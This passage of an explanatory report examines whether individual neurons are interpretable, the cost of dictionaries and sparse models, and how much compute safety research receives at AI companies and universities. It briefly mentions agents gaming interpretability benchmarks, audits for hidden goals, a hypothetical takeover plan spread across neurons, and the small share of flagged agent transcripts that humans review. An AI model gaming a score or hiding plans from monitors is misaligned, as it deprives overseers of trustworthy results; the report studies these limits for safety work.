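Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. Its method deliberately splits each neuron's meaning into separate clusters, and an early stage found about five per neuron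 in one layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Tests on language models

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations to zero increased its loss by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

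AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, a language model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with SAE labels, this kind of test can overstate precision. If a neuron is strongly active in 3% of passages, and the model is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, only about 37% of the passages it picks out would strongly activate the neuron.

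A harder test replaced a neuron's output with values predicted from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, the predicted values repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, which explains activations that otherwise seem arbitrary. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

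*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* used neurons for safety tasks without any training. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. So on detection, neurons have the same weakness as SAEs, but they don't require training a dictionary.

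Neurons may work for tracing computations too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and built a circuit-tracing method on them. But Anthropic's researchers had earlier found transcoders clearly more interpretable than neurons for circuit tracing, so the question remains open.

### What readable neurons would mean for dictionaries

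If neurons are readable, most of the compute for dictionaries is unnecessary. Neurons need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error and don't change with a random seed. They stay in the same positions when a developer fine-tunes a model, so researchers can compare two checkpoints neuron by neuron without retraining a dictionary.

Labelling would become the main cost. Each neuron in K2 has three lists of 7,168 weights, so a model with 1.04 trillion parameters can have at most about 48 million neurons, or 97 million poles at two per neuron. Labelling every pole would cost about $43,000 at the rate estimated earlier for SAE latents. In one study, labels and scores cost nine cents per latent, and at that rate the total would be $8.7 million. Using agents to run experiments on each neuron could cost more.

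Interpreting the neurons active on a single token would be harder than interpreting the active latents of an SAE. K2 uses about 18,000 neurons per layer on each token. If 7.8% of them matter, as in the Qwen experiment, that leaves about 1,400 to interpret in each layer, compared with at most about 300 active latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

Rare concepts would remain difficult because K2's 48 million neurons can't include one for each of a billion concepts, so the model must represent many of them through combinations of neurons. Nanda objected in Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. K2's neurons form about 10¹⁵ pairs, so nobody could check them all. A complete list of accurately labeled neurons would be a real advance, but it wouldn't be enough to certify that a model has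 no dangerous plans.

### Models trained to be sparse

Developers could also train models to be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, studies small models whose training forces most weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so researchers can trace them individually.

For a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on each task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model did depend on it.

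*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

OpenAI's researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Training a sparse K2 would then take compute in the same range as the higher estimate for training a billion-latent dictionary at every layer. A sparse K2 would also need more compute for every answer, whereas training dictionaries would leave the compute needed to run K2 unchanged.

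Using sparse models to explain part of an existing model might take less compute. The OpenAI researchers trained small sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. The combined system still has to predict text well when some layers come from one model and some from the other. Researchers could then make a change in the sparse model and test its effect in the ordinary one. A sparse model that only had to cover a narrow behaviour, such as deciding whether to refuse a request, might not need to match the full ability of the model it explains.

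## How much compute safety researchers have

Safety researchers at a frontier AI company could probably run nearly every experiment whose compute needs have been estimated so far, if the company gave them the chips. Most university groups couldn't, and no amount of compute would let them study the internals of Claude or GPT, because the companies keep the weights private. Few figures on compute budgets for safety research are public. The most recent is from Anthropic, where safety work got about 6% of R&D compute in one week of July 2026.

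### Is safety research short of compute?

The dispute comes from a wider argument about automating safety research. Several AI companies plan to use AI systems about as capable as people to work out how to keep more capable systems safe. A critic of these plans pointed out that the companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small minority of them to safety. They would probably divide their AI researchers the same way.

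One reply was that AI systems that do research might help safety more than they help capability research (making models more capable). Capability research needs enormous training runs, so extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Safety researchers rarely need runs near that size, and they can do some of their work with no compute at all. If safety research mainly lacks ideas and people, even 5% of a company's resources might achieve a lot once AI can do the work.

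The critic's counterexample was Anthropic's 2024 statement about finding all of a model's features. People who cite it expect that many other expensive safety experiments would be worth running if compute were cheap. The critic added that Anthropic says it has to build frontier models to do safety research on them. If so, safety research will need more compute as models grow.

Researchers plan around the compute they have, so the lack of expensive safety experiments is only weak evidence that nobody needs them. OpenAI's researchers, for example, steered with only a selection of latents. But the 2024 statement is also a poor guide to what researchers ordinarily need, because it concerns a complete list of features, which wider dictionaries might never provide. Most of the experiments that auditors have left undone would cost between a few hundred dollars and a few million, so whether compute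 is the obstacle depends mainly on who wants to run them.

### What became of OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of compute for safety in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It promised to devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", over four years, to aligning AI much smarter than people. It also announced a new Superalignment team, whose plans included automated searches for problems inside models.

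OpenAI's pledge covered 20% of the compute it had in July 2023, not any it would buy later. If its compute has grown tenfold since, the pledged amount is 2% of what it has now.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its compute budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or 1% to 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. The same person said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

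Five US senators then asked OpenAI, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, whether it would keep the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute safety research was getting. OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It said it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. In its answer on compute, it didn't say how much safety teams had received.

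The original announcement allows this reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically meet the pledge. But outsiders can't check whether it does, because the pledge has no schedule, no definition of safety work and no published total.

A company's reported share of compute for safety depends heavily on what it counts as safety compute. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. Monitoring may prevent serious accidents, but it doesn't give interpretability researchers any GPUs. A company that counted it as safety compute could report a large share while its researchers still waited for GPUs.

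### Shares and proposals in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's figures for 13 to 20 July, safety got about 6% of the company's total AI R&D compute and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven R&D. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

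The higher share for AI-driven work fits the idea that safety research uses more labour and fewer large training runs than capability research. But one week is a small sample, and a large training run that started or ended that week could have changed the result. The percentages also don't show how many GPU-hours safety researchers had. No company seems to publish how much compute it gives to interpretability, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published comparable figures for safety as a whole.

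Some people want binding minimums. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The comparison is shaky because the cost of making a reactor safe doesn't show how many useful AI experiments there are to run. ptd accepts that 25% wouldn't be enough and mainly wants to set a precedent.

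Giving safety researchers more compute leaves less for other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. Taking it from customers causes no such delay, and is the smaller sacrifice when customers would gain a lot from the finished frontier model.

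In Gan's model, with baseline settings, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. These figures can't settle the dispute over compute, because the model assumes that more safety compute produces knowledge that reduces risk. Someone who thinks safety research is short of ideas would reject that assumption.

### The same experiment at a company and a university

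Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's first open suite of dictionaries, used at least 6 × 10²² FLOP of compute. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, about 8,000 times as much. At the GPU efficiency Anthropic assumed for Gemma and the rental prices used earlier, the suite would cost about $67,000 to $100,000 and Grok 4 about $560 million to $830 million. Gemma Scope 2 was larger, but even if it used ten times as much compute as the first suite, that would be about a thousandth of Grok 4's.

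If a company's R&D compute for a year equaled the compute used to train Grok 4, six percent of it would be worth $33 million to $50 million. That would pay more than thirty times over for new dictionaries at all 61 layers of Kimi K2 and fifty checkpoints. It wouldn't pay for a billion-latent dictionary at even one layer if the data had to grow in proportion to width.

A university group might have one machine with eight GPUs. The table compares that with Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs. It assumes that each GPU runs at the same speed as in the earlier estimates and that the work divides perfectly among the GPUs.

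| Experiment on one layer of K2 | GPU-hours | Eight GPUs | All of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary, 1 million latents | 585 | 3 days | 6 minutes |
| Nine seeds at five sparsity levels | 5,200 | 27 days | 1 hour |
| New dictionary at each of fifty checkpoints | 29,000 | 5 months | 5 hours |
| Steering with every latent in a dictionary of 2 million | 63,000 | 11 months | 12 hours |
| One billion latents, proportional data | 105 million | Too little memory | 2.2 years |

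A university group with enough time could therefore train a dictionary for a very large open model, but it couldn't easily repeat the work with different seeds or follow a model through training. Some experiments, such as training a Haiku-sized cross-layer transcoder for K2, are too large for its machine no matter how much time it has.

Public machines are big enough for nearly all of this, but safety researchers have to compete for time on them with researchers in fields such as medicine and climate science. The Alignment Project, a fund the UK's AI Security Institute started in 2025, also offers grants of up to £1 million and access to cloud compute. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric hosts large open models so that researchers can study their activations without owning the hardware. There seems to be no public total for the compute that governments and charities give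 to AI safety.

Supporters of independent safety organisations think grantmakers, governments and cloud companies could together provide several million dollars' worth of extra compute. Three million dollars would buy 1 million to 1.5 million GPU-hours, enough to repeat the fifty-checkpoint experiment at least 34 times. That would be a big change for a field that mostly tests ideas on small models.

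### What compute can't replace

Outsiders can't train a dictionary on a closed model, because that requires the model's activations and companies normally give customers only its text output. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without access to the weights or training data. Open models such as K2 work well for developing methods, but an audit of K2 doesn't show whether Claude has a hidden goal.

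Deeper access can also come with limits on what outsiders may publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually detailed access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Although the assessment didn't concern interpretability, an audit of a model's internals could raise the same problem. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

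Good engineers can help a group more than extra GPUs. Goodfire's pipeline for K2 collects activations 140 times as fast as its example of a naive setup, so a group without such software could waste nearly everything it spends on this step. Goodfire has published its approach, but a group still needs engineers to build and maintain a similar system.

Researchers also need time to read the results. A single latent could flag 10,000 transcripts out of a million, and one person spending five minutes on each would need about five months to read them.

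The release date also limits how many experiments researchers can run. With 217 GPUs, they could train all 45 dictionaries in the seeds-and-sparsity experiment in a day. More GPUs wouldn't shorten the next steps by much, because researchers have to understand each result before designing the next experiment. If they get the final model two weeks before release, they may have time for only a few rounds of experiments.

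### AI agents as researchers

AI agents could relieve the shortage of people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap after 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

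Assuming the humans worked 40 hours each, the agents worked about ten times as many hours, so the humans closed more of the gap per hour. But the last part of a gap is often the hardest to close, and the agents cost only about $22 an hour. If this result carries over to other problems, a safety team with money for compute could buy much more research labour from agents than it could get by hiring people.

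Work on dictionaries looks well suited to agents because an agent can change the training loss, train a dictionary and get a score without asking anyone. Testing 1,000 ideas on Gemma-2-2B, each at six sparsity levels, would cost about $1,000. Testing the same ideas on one layer of K2, with a million latents and stored activations, would cost $1.3 million to $1.9 million. With enough agents, a team would have far more ideas than it had GPUs to test them.

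Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses this limit for AI research in general. If progress depends on experiments that need a lot of compute, adding AI researchers may eventually stop helping unless compute also grows. Interpretability researchers can avoid some of this limit by testing ideas on small models first, but an audit of a large model has to use that model.

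Several SAE benchmarks barely distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones, so an agent told to raise the score could succeed without finding anything useful. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes two possible futures. In one, safety research depends on new concepts and has few clear signals of success, so it falls behind as AI speeds up capability research. In the other, AI solves important problems in interpretability while a lack of compute holds back capability research. Dictionary training resembles the second future because agents get a score after every run, but deciding whether a latent represents deception is closer to the first.

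In 2026 people were still a bottleneck even at Anthropic, where Claude led 26% of AI R&D work by August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend that, with enough compute, could end in AI designing its own successor. According to The Decoder, only compute would limit the pace of progress in that scenario, but for now human code review is the bottleneck. The Decoder connects this to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that hasn't been sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If human review takes a fifth of an audit's time, faster agents can't make the audit more than five times as fast.

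People can read only a small fraction of the transcripts from Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. Mint reports that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.
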